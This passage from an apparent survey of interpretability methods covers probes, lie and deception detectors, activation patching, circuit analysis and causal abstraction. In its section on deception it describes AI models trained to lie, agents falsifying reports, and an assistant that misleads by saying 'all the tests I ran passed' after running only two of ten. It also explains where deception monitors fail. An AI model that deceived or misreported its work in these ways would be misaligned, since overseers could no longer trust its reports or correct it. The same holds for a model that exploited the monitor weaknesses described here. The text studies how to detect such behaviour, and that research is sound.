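If the probe does well on many new statements, the activations must contain information that separates the true ones from the false ones. But suppose the network's later layers use only the first entry to produce an answer. A probe that uses only the second entry would still classify all three statements correctly. Setting the second entry to zero would make the probe fail but would not change the network's answers.

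### How much of the work the probe does

A powerful enough probe can score well by learning the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this with selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict which of 45 parts of speech each word in a sentence was. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its assigned part of speech.

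| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the large neural network can memorise almost anything, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because each word's identity is easier to read there.

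Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control task, which makes the task unlike language and easy to solve by memorising. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method scored 74.48% on the control task. This made it the least selective method in the study by that measure, although another test in the same study had suggested the opposite. A control score depends on the activations as well as the probe, as the comparison of ELMo's layers also suggests.

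Selectivity is still worth reporting, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents it as a standard check. But the survey goes too far in taking high selectivity to show that the activations encode the target property. If every true statement in a dataset is also familiar, a probe for familiarity will be just as selective as a probe for truth.

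### True and false statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a classifier on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about one subject. Its average accuracy on the best layer was 71% for Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% for Meta's Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. When they showed OPT a few labelled examples and asked it about new statements, its accuracy was about 54%.

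Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a neural network with three hidden layers and about 1.09 million parameters, far more than there were statements. To check for memorisation, they shuffled the labels and retrained it. It then fitted 62.5% of its training examples, compared with 86.4% with the real labels. So it could memorise some of the labels, but not enough to explain the result.

The classifier did worse on 245 statements that OPT had written. Its accuracy at the best layer was 64%, or 71% after the researchers used some of these statements to choose a better cut-off. It labelled about 70% of the statements true when about half were, and Azaria and Mitchell suspected that it might label anything plausible as true. Their title also claims more than they tested, because the labels record whether a statement is true, and OPT may be mistaken rather than lying when it writes a false one.

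Levinstein and Herrmann, whose four requirements for belief appeared earlier, tested the same approach on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). A probe trained on other topics classified 82.6% of scientific facts correctly. When they inserted a negation, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 40.8%, which is worse than guessing. Training on the original facts and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 52.6%.

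The two-entry example shows how this can happen. Suppose that negating a statement reverses both its truth value and the first entry, but leaves the second entry unchanged.

| Statement | Activation | Score with w = (1, 2) | Score with w = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins are birds (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Penguins are fish (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Penguins are not fish (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
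| Penguins are not birds (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The original probe misclassifies both negated statements. If we include them in training, the average true activation becomes (1, 0) and the average false one becomes (−1, 0). The new probe uses only the first entry and classifies all four statements correctly.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found this pattern in real models. They approximated each activation as

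a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for ordinary statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while t_P points from false to true in ordinary statements and from true to false in negated ones. In the table, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2). A probe trained only on ordinary statements learns a mixture of the two.

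Bürger and colleagues separated true from false statements along the direction t_G with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The direction also worked for German statements and for statements joined by "and" or "or", and they found similar pairs of directions in several model families. Although trained only on simple facts, a classifier built on this finding detected the model's own lies with 94% accuracy.

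This is a good answer to the failure on negations, but it doesn't resolve Levinstein and Herrmann's worry, described earlier, that truth coincides with common belief on settled facts. A direction that tracks whether most people believe a statement would also work on negated statements and German translations.

They also doubt that an accurate probe reads the model's beliefs. Someone could forecast share prices very well by predicting the opposite of whatever an always-wrong uncle says, but the forecasts would not be the uncle's opinions, and he would still buy the wrong shares. Similarly, a probe trained on correct labels may extract truth from a model without identifying what the model believes.

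### Looking for truth without labels

One way to avoid this dependence on human labels is to look for a direction that behaves as truth should. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, called their method contrast-consistent search, or CCS. They turn a question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). They subtract the average activation for each ending so that the probe can't simply detect "Yes" and "No". Then they train a linear probe to minimise

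L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

Neither term of the loss uses the correct answer. The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. A probe could avoid that penalty by always answering 0.5, so the second term penalizes it when neither probability is near 0. If the probe gives the cat texts 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

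Over ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% when Burns and colleagues used the models' own answers after correcting for bias towards one option. Probes trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tested the effect of putting a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. This suggests that the activations still contained the correct answer when the model's output was wrong.

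But many things other than truth satisfy the formula, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). If h is any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe can output p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the second term is also 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, but in the animal example it answers "yes" to every question that mentions an animal and "no" to all the others.

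A second theorem shows that any CCS probe can be transformed into one that gives arbitrary answers without changing a symmetrical version of the loss. Neither theorem shows that training will find such a probe or that it could be linear, so Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS and two simpler methods on film reviews. They added "Banana" to a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the other half. All three methods fell to chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The simpler methods mostly learned which word was present. Many of the CCS probes did too, some with 100% accuracy, but others that differed only in their random starting values did not.

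This is a little surprising, because both texts in a pair contain the same word. A direction that only detected "Banana" would give both texts the same score, which the loss penalises. The probe must have found a direction in which the word reverses the effect of the ending. CCS found such a direction even for a random word, which shows that activations contain much else it could find.

A more realistic version added the opinion of a character, Alice, who "thinks it is positive" or "thinks it is negative". The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt described only Alice's general views, so the model had to infer her opinion of each text. Almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the texts where those views applied. Language models have to represent what many people believe to predict what they will write,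 and each person's beliefs are as consistent under negation as the model's own would be.

Even without distractions, Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes were right only 50–57% of the time on simple facts and their negations, despite achieving a low loss. On two of the three layers they tested, the probes had mostly learned which sentences contained a negation, even after the subtraction meant to hide it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to an assumption in the method. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and CCS then relies on knowledge being the next most prominent. That may be true of many ordinary questions, which would explain the good results of Burns and colleagues, but the loss doesn't ensure it.

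### From falsehood to deception

Recent studies mostly try to detect lying or deception, which requires labels for what the model believes as well as for what is true. The dataset Liars' Bench is a common source. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses transcripts in which a reply counts as a lie if the researchers told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise answers correctly. This excludes honest mistakes. But if the honest replies come without an instruction to deceive, a probe can do well by detecting the instruction instead of the lie. The study therefore also tests its probes on three other types of lie, though only one of its four models has data for all three.

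A model can also say something false without trying to deceive anyone, for example when a user has asked it to play a flat-earther. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes on answers that a model gave while playing a persona with false views, and found that many of them failed. It also points out that some probes presented as deception detectors were actually trained to detect lies.

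A probe that detects false statements can also miss deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some open models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. For example, an assistant that has run only two of its ten tests might report that "all the tests I ran passed". A probe that correctly classifies this sentence as true will not flag it.

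Training examples can also hide the difference between truth and obedience. If the model is told to answer truthfully in every example and does so, the true answer is always the answer its instructions prescribe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) observes that a probe for truth and a probe for the prescribed answer would then have identical training labels, so they would be the same probe. The labels differ only when the instructions call for a false answer. On those examples they are exact opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. An earlier study reported a truth probe with an AUROC of 0.374 on prompted deception. If the instructions in its examples all called for false answers, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.626 for the prescribed answer, and it may never have measured truth.

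In the same paper, ordinary testing failed to distinguish two probes that performed very differently when truth and instructions conflicted. Both were perfect on new examples in which the model followed truthful instructions, but on the same set of conflict trials, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

When a probe fails in a new setting, the information may have disappeared from the activations or may lie in a different direction. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) checks for this by training a fresh probe on half of the new dataset and testing it on the other half. If the fresh probe does well where the old one failed, the activations still distinguish the new lies from honest answers, and the old probe used the wrong direction. However, this check requires labels from the new setting, which nobody has for the lies of a deployed model.

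The broadest comparison suggests that the failures matter most when models have been trained to lie. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. Two were probes, including a new kind that reads the model's activations when it is asked, after answering, whether it lied. When prompts induced the lies, all four detectors did better on more capable models. Both probes, and a detector based on the probabilities of output words, were much less accurate on 13 models that had been trained to say things they did not believe.

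Only another model that read the written reasoning still did well. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the scores on lies and honest answers, was 0.82, where guessing gets 0.5. Cooney cautions that this score is partly an artefact, because he had used the written reasoning to verify what the 13 models believed. He concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs.

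### Detection rates and false alarms

A monitor that runs on millions of conversations must produce very few false alarms. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all honest answers, so developers need to know how many deceptive answers a probe detects at a threshold they could use.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe on Llama 3.3 70B caught 95–99% of deceptive responses in their tests when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chats. *AgentDecept* (2026), which put AI agents under pressure while they used software tools, had much worse results. Although its probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979, it detected 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the researchers allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when they allowed 1%.

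Even a 2% false alarm rate per turn may be too high, because an agent takes many turns. If false alarms were independent, an honest run of 50 turns would have a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). They probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower the figure, but the developer would still have to investigate many honest agents.

Another difficulty is that the deceptive runs came from Google's Gemini, while the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a replay of those runs. The probe therefore shows that falsification can be recognised from the activations of a model reading the transcript. That could be useful for monitoring, but it is not evidence that anything inside Gemini represented the report as false.

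*Telling FIBS* (2026) concludes that probes can detect sabotage and catch deception that the model never puts into words. The researchers trained linear probes separately on six layers, from about a third of the way through the model to near its end, and compared them with small neural networks that read the same layers. Probes could contribute most when deception leaves no trace in the text, since people can detect other deception by reading. But these are also the cases that researchers have the most trouble labeling correctly.

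### Sparse autoencoder features as probes

A single SAE feature is a kind of linear probe, but its weights weren't trained to predict deception or truth. An ordinary probe trained on plenty of labelled data should therefore do at least as well. Researchers hoped that SAE features would match the model's own concepts, so that a classifier built from a few of them would need less data and be less likely to rely on coincidences in the training set.

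In 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether classifiers built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features improve on simpler methods, using 113 classification datasets. They focused on conditions that should have favoured SAEs, including scarce data, wrong labels and a change of setting between training and testing. The SAE classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported a similar result that year for detecting harmful requests. A linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of request. No single SAE feature worked well, and combinations of about twenty features worked on familiar requests but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

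One reason may be that SAE features depend on the text used to train the SAE. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a feature for refusing requests, found with chat data, failed to carry over to ordinary web text. An SAE can still be the better tool when nobody knows what to look for, because a probe can find only a property that someone has labeled. But once there are labels for deception, these comparisons give little reason to expect an SAE feature to detect it more reliably than a probe.

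### The board inside an Othello model

Othello is a cleaner test for probes than lying, because the rules determine every label. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips lines of the opponent's discs. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", without giving it the board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves almost without error.

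Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of about 20%. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7% on the best layer, compared with about 26% on a copy of the network with random weights, so their low error depended on what the network had learned in training.

To test whether the model used this information, the researchers altered its activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, then checked which moves the model predicted. If the model used the board, its predictions should have been legal on the altered board, which no longer matched the moves in the input. The predictions did follow the altered board, with errors per position falling from 2.68 without the change to the activations to 0.12 with it. The method worked even for arrangements of discs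 that no legal game could produce, which the model could not have memorised.

The first linear probes did poorly because of how the squares were labelled. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg relabelled them as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move, and linear probes were then more than 99% accurate. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so the direction for black reverses with every move, much as t_P reverses with negation. Anyone who had stopped at the first linear probes would have wrongly concluded that the model had no simple representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues also showed that adding a single vector to the activation could change the model's predictions as if a disc had been flipped.

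Later work supports a more limited claim than many people drew from these results. They took the results as proof that language models can form a world model, an internal picture of the situation behind the text. In 2024, Lin, Karvonen and colleagues examined how an Othello model computes the state of the board and found many narrow rules, each applying to a few squares after a particular move. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues further trained Othello models to output whole boards. The models often output the wrong board, but one with the same legal moves as the correct board. They seem to have learned mainly to distinguish positions by their legal next moves.

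Even so, the experiments with altered discs show that the model uses something like a board when it predicts a move. The evidence that this is a "world model" is thin if the term implies that the board should help with new tasks, such as counting discs or judging who is winning. If the term means only an internal record that tracks the game and affects the next prediction, the evidence for one in Othello is already better than any evidence for a truth direction in a large language model.

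## Intervening on activations and observing the output

When the Othello researchers altered their model's activations, its predicted moves changed to match. An experiment like this can show that a model uses information in its activations, which a probe's accuracy can't show. But the intervention may produce its effect through a mechanism the model doesn't ordinarily use. Researchers have argued about this most in studies of how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, chooses between two names.

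### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a component to see whether the model's output gets worse. A researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces the component's output with a neutral value, lets the later layers run as usual, and compares the result with the original. Zero is the simplest neutral value, but if a component outputs about 5 on every prompt, later layers may rely on that 5, so setting it to zero can disrupt them even if the component carries no information about the prompt. Mean ablation avoids this by using the component's average output over many similar prompts. This removes what varies between the prompts, such as which name appears, but keeps what they share, such as the fact that a name comes next.

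Activation patching replaces an activation from a model's run on one prompt with the corresponding activation from its run on another. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the output of one component. She then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that component's output with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

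Steering adds a vector to the activations. To make a model refuse more requests, a researcher can average its activations over prompts it refuses, subtract the average over prompts it answers, and call the difference v. On a new prompt, she replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. She then checks whether refusals become more common as α increases.

Patching experiments usually compare a clean prompt with a corrupted one that differs in a single respect. For example, the clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John". Researchers often measure the output by the logit difference, which in this case is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". A difference of 3 means "Mary" is about 20 times as probable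 as "John" (e³ ≈ 20).

Say the difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt, patches in one component from the clean run, and gets 1.5. The normalised patching effect is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75.

The patch restored three quarters of the difference between the two prompts. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean result completely. The effect can also fall outside this range. A patched result of −3.6 gives an effect of −0.1, and 4.2 gives 1.2.

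The effects of separate components need not add up to 1. If either of two components can produce the correct answer alone, patching either one into the corrupted run gives an effect of 1, but ablating either one in the clean run changes nothing. If both are needed, patching in only one gives an effect of 0, while ablating either one makes the answer wrong. A researcher who only patches or only ablates can therefore miss a component that matters.

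### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) called the task of completing such sentences indirect object identification. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, with an average logit difference of 3.56. This measure is lenient, because it counts an answer as right whenever "Mary" outscores "John", even if some other word scores higher than both. Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, reports an accuracy of 79.7%.

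A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads (units that move information between tokens) carry out this procedure. They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, which changes what one head sends directly to chosen later components and stops the change from travelling through other heads. They sorted the 26 heads into seven classes.

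| Class of heads | Claimed role in "When Mary and John … John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|
| Previous Token | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token | At the second "John", find the first and signal its position |
| Induction | Detect the same repetition using what the Previous Token heads copied |
| S-Inhibition | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
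| Name Mover | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | Copy the name if the Name Movers have been ablated |

Evidence besides patching also supports the Name Movers. On average, these heads gave 59% of their attention to the right name. The researchers also tested whether the heads copy names in general by passing the model's internal representations of various names through each head's weights. More than 95% of the time, the input name was among the top five output words, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

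Further patching experiments tested whether the signal that the S-Inhibition heads receive identifies the repeated name ("avoid John") or its position ("avoid the second name"). When the researchers patched in outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction heads from sentences with altered positions, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the name but kept its position, it fell less than 8% as much. The signal apparently identifies the name mostly by its position.

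Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake the model would make. If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the sentence that introduces John and Mary and the one in which John hands something over. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. This is good evidence that repetition matters, though they concede that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

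Their account leaves out the network's other main components, the feed-forward layers (MLPs) that transform each token separately. Ablating every MLP after the first layer left the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads are therefore at most the part of the mechanism that moves information between tokens.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model, and F(C) the average when they mean-ablate every head outside the circuit C.

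A circuit is faithful if it does the task as well as the full model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit scored about 3.10, or 87% of the model's 3.56.

A circuit can pass this test and still leave out much of what the model uses. If two sets of heads can each do the whole task, either set will be perfectly faithful alone. Completeness therefore asks whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after the researchers remove the same set of heads K from both. For every K within the circuit,

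|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where ∖ means "without". It was small when they chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the sets that would do most damage to their claim, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. The circuit failed its hardest test, and the sets that exposed the failure mixed heads from several classes in ways the researchers couldn't explain.

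Minimality asks whether every head is needed. For each head v, there should be some set K such that removing v as well makes a difference:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|.

Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. The test was easy to pass, since the researchers could choose a different K for each head and some of the effects were small.

A simpler circuit, without the Backup and Negative Name Movers, shows why faithfulness is not enough. Its score differed from the whole model's by only 0.1, a smaller gap than the full circuit's, but it did much worse on completeness when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of attention heads.

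Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident, when they ablated all the Name Movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any copies. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over, and the researchers classed the eight with the largest effect as backups. Before the ablation, only four of the eight behaved much like Name Movers. The researchers suspect that the model developed this redundancy because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

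A small effect from ablating a component is therefore weak evidence that the component does little. Similarly, if removing a direction labelled "deception" left a model just as deceptive, the model might still normally use that direction and switch to something else when it is gone.

### The same circuit with different scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then used several methods to retest Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular tokens, but had ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at those tokens, which fits the description better, the median score rose well above 100%. Scores were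 lower when they ablated at every token and when they replaced activations with values from another prompt instead of an average. Across all the methods, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

The score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences first or calculate a percentage for each prompt first. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating the percentages first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives their circuit a much higher score. The percentages for single prompts varied widely, reaching tens of thousands of per cent on a few. A circuit can therefore average 87% and still behave very differently from the model on many prompts.

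Some of the disagreement arises because the methods test different things. Zero ablation deletes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit has to include whatever works that out. Mean ablation over prompts that all call for a name preserves this information, so the circuit doesn't have to work it out. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, and that no circuit is best for a set of prompts until someone specifies the ablation and the measure. But this doesn't justify every difference, because anyone who claims to have found the mechanism for choosing names means one that exists whether you average before or after dividing.

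Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the informal criteria into statistical tests. The tests check whether the circuit and the original model each outperform the other on about half of the prompts, whether the model's performance with the circuit removed is unrelated to the original model's, and whether every connection in the circuit matters more than a useless one added at random.

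The circuit for indirect object identification failed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences, in a much smaller transformer, passed the second and third. Two circuits that researchers had built into transformers by hand passed all three, so the standard is achievable. A pass shows only that the data revealed no problem with the circuit, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss such problems. A failure is stronger evidence because it means the data contradicted the ideal.

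The failure on minimality doesn't contradict the earlier result, since Wang and colleagues tested heads while Shi and colleagues tested connections. Removing about 20% of the circuit's connections had little effect on its faithfulness. Still, the circuit matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. These results suggest that Wang and colleagues found many of the important heads but were wrong about exactly which parts belonged in the circuit.

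A result from Shi and colleagues gives reason for caution about judging a circuit by how much its removal hurts performance. When they removed components by patching in values from altered prompts, removing the circuit hurt performance more than removing the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation.

### A patch can open a new route

An intervention can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Suppose the activation along some direction lies between −1 and 4 on ordinary text, and a researcher steers it to 30. The later layers never received such a value during training, so the output may show only how the network breaks down. Zero ablation and random noise carry the same risk. Patching is safer, because each inserted value comes from a real run, but it can still create a combination of values that never occurs naturally.

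The danger is greater when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that has three hidden units and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The network copies its input x into h₁ and h₃. Unit h₁ has no connection to the output, and h₂ has one but is always 0, so only h₃ carries x to the output. They patch the network's state on one input into its run on another, for example from x = 5 into x = 1.

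| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Normal, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| x = 1, with h₃ patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| x = 1, patched along (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch works as well as the one on h₃, although its direction, (1, 1, 0), combines a disconnected unit, h₁, with a dormant one, h₂. The two normal runs differ along this direction because h₁ differs. Patching moves the activation along the whole direction, so it also raises h₂ to 2. This changes the output through a connection that the network doesn't normally use. Anyone who judged the patch by its output would conclude that this direction carries x.

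Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in the intended way. They applied it to the feed-forward part of layer 8, which lies between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers. Wang and colleagues had not found this part to be important. Patching one direction there to reverse the signal about which name comes first removed 46.7% of the logit difference, but patching the entire feed-forward part of the layer increased the logit difference by 8%.

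They then removed the portion of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output. Patching what remained reduced the logit difference by only 13.5%. Patching a direction in the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to, reduced it by 140.7%, meaning that the average preference switched to the wrong name. After the same correction, the reduction was still 127.5%.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They apply the correction to h₃, which everyone agrees carries the signal in the small network. The portion of h₃'s direction that can't affect the output is (0, −0.4, 0.8), since 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this direction raises the output to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would also classify h₃, the correct answer, as an illusion.

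This calculation depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length 1, as in the original code, patching along it gives exactly 5 and h₃ passes, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their objection. The (1, 1, 0) direction also passes, because only one direction in this network affects the output and the correction turns both candidates into it. Their broader objection therefore still holds, since the test can't distinguish the two directions in the example meant to explain the problem.

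Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the labels in the small network are somewhat artificial, because rotating its hidden units makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. But they argue that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components, which is much harder to justify.

Wu and colleagues also think the GPT-2 result is too weak to show anything. The patch in the feed-forward layer made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, while they report success rates of about 85% for DAS on another task and model. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, and that three such shifts would be enough to change the answer.

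The 8% increase is the best evidence for Makelov and colleagues' argument. If this part of the layer normally passed later heads information about which name comes first, replacing all of it should have changed the information they received. This part of the layer might contain two signals that cancel each other out. That would be a real fact about the network, but it would still be wrong to claim that the direction carries the name's position in ordinary use. Hacking took our ability to use something as a reason to believe in it, but that is not enough here, because the experiment may have created the route that it uses.

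### Matching a network to an algorithm

The claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm is stronger than the claim that a component affects the output. Causal abstraction makes the stronger claim precise. A researcher matches each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network's activations, then checks whether changing the variable and changing the matching part have the same effect.

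For example, the variable could be the position of the repeated name, which is second in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and first in "When Alice and Bob went to the park, Alice gave a ball to". If the researcher copies the value "first" from the algorithm's run on the Alice sentence into its run on the Mary sentence, the algorithm discards Mary and answers "John". The researcher then patches the matching activations from the network's run on the Alice sentence into its run on the Mary sentence and checks whether the network also answers "John". The interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such trials on which the network and the algorithm agree.

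The matching activations might not be whole neurons, so researchers apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, that converts the activation to new coordinates. They patch one or more of these coordinates and then convert the result back. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map between activations and an algorithm's variables is unrestricted, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different activations and that the network can produce every possible output from some activation. They also reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on indirect object identification by training flexible maps on language models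 with random weights, which can't do the task at all.

A flexible map can make the intervention succeed by doing the task itself. Even a random network's activation identifies the prompt, so a powerful map can compute which name occurs twice and store the answer in one coordinate. After the patch, it can convert the coordinates back into whatever activation makes the network output the required name. A powerful probe can also learn the task itself, but here even a successful intervention doesn't rule that problem out.

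Restricting the maps to linear ones blocks the proof, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that neuroscientists disagree about whether linear maps are too permissive or too strict. It also cites small networks that store sequences of symbols in a plainly non-linear way. As of August 2025, it reported no known causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. This is some support for linear maps, but researchers who mostly use linear methods are likely to miss non-linear representations.

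Sutter and colleagues suggest no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, but they found that as training went on, simpler maps were enough to match the network to the algorithm perfectly. Researchers could therefore report how complex a map they needed for the trained network and for a random copy. If both need an equally complex map, the match is little evidence of what the network learned.

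### Observation, intervention and counterfactuals

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that many interpretability claims go beyond their evidence in a predictable way. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which separates questions about what occurs together, what happens after a change, and what would have happened in a particular case. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

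| Kind of question | Question about refusal | What the evidence supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do certain activations accompany refusals? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | Whether the layer helps to produce refusals |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, or works on new attacks |
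| Counterfactual | On this prompt, which the model answered, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal here | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

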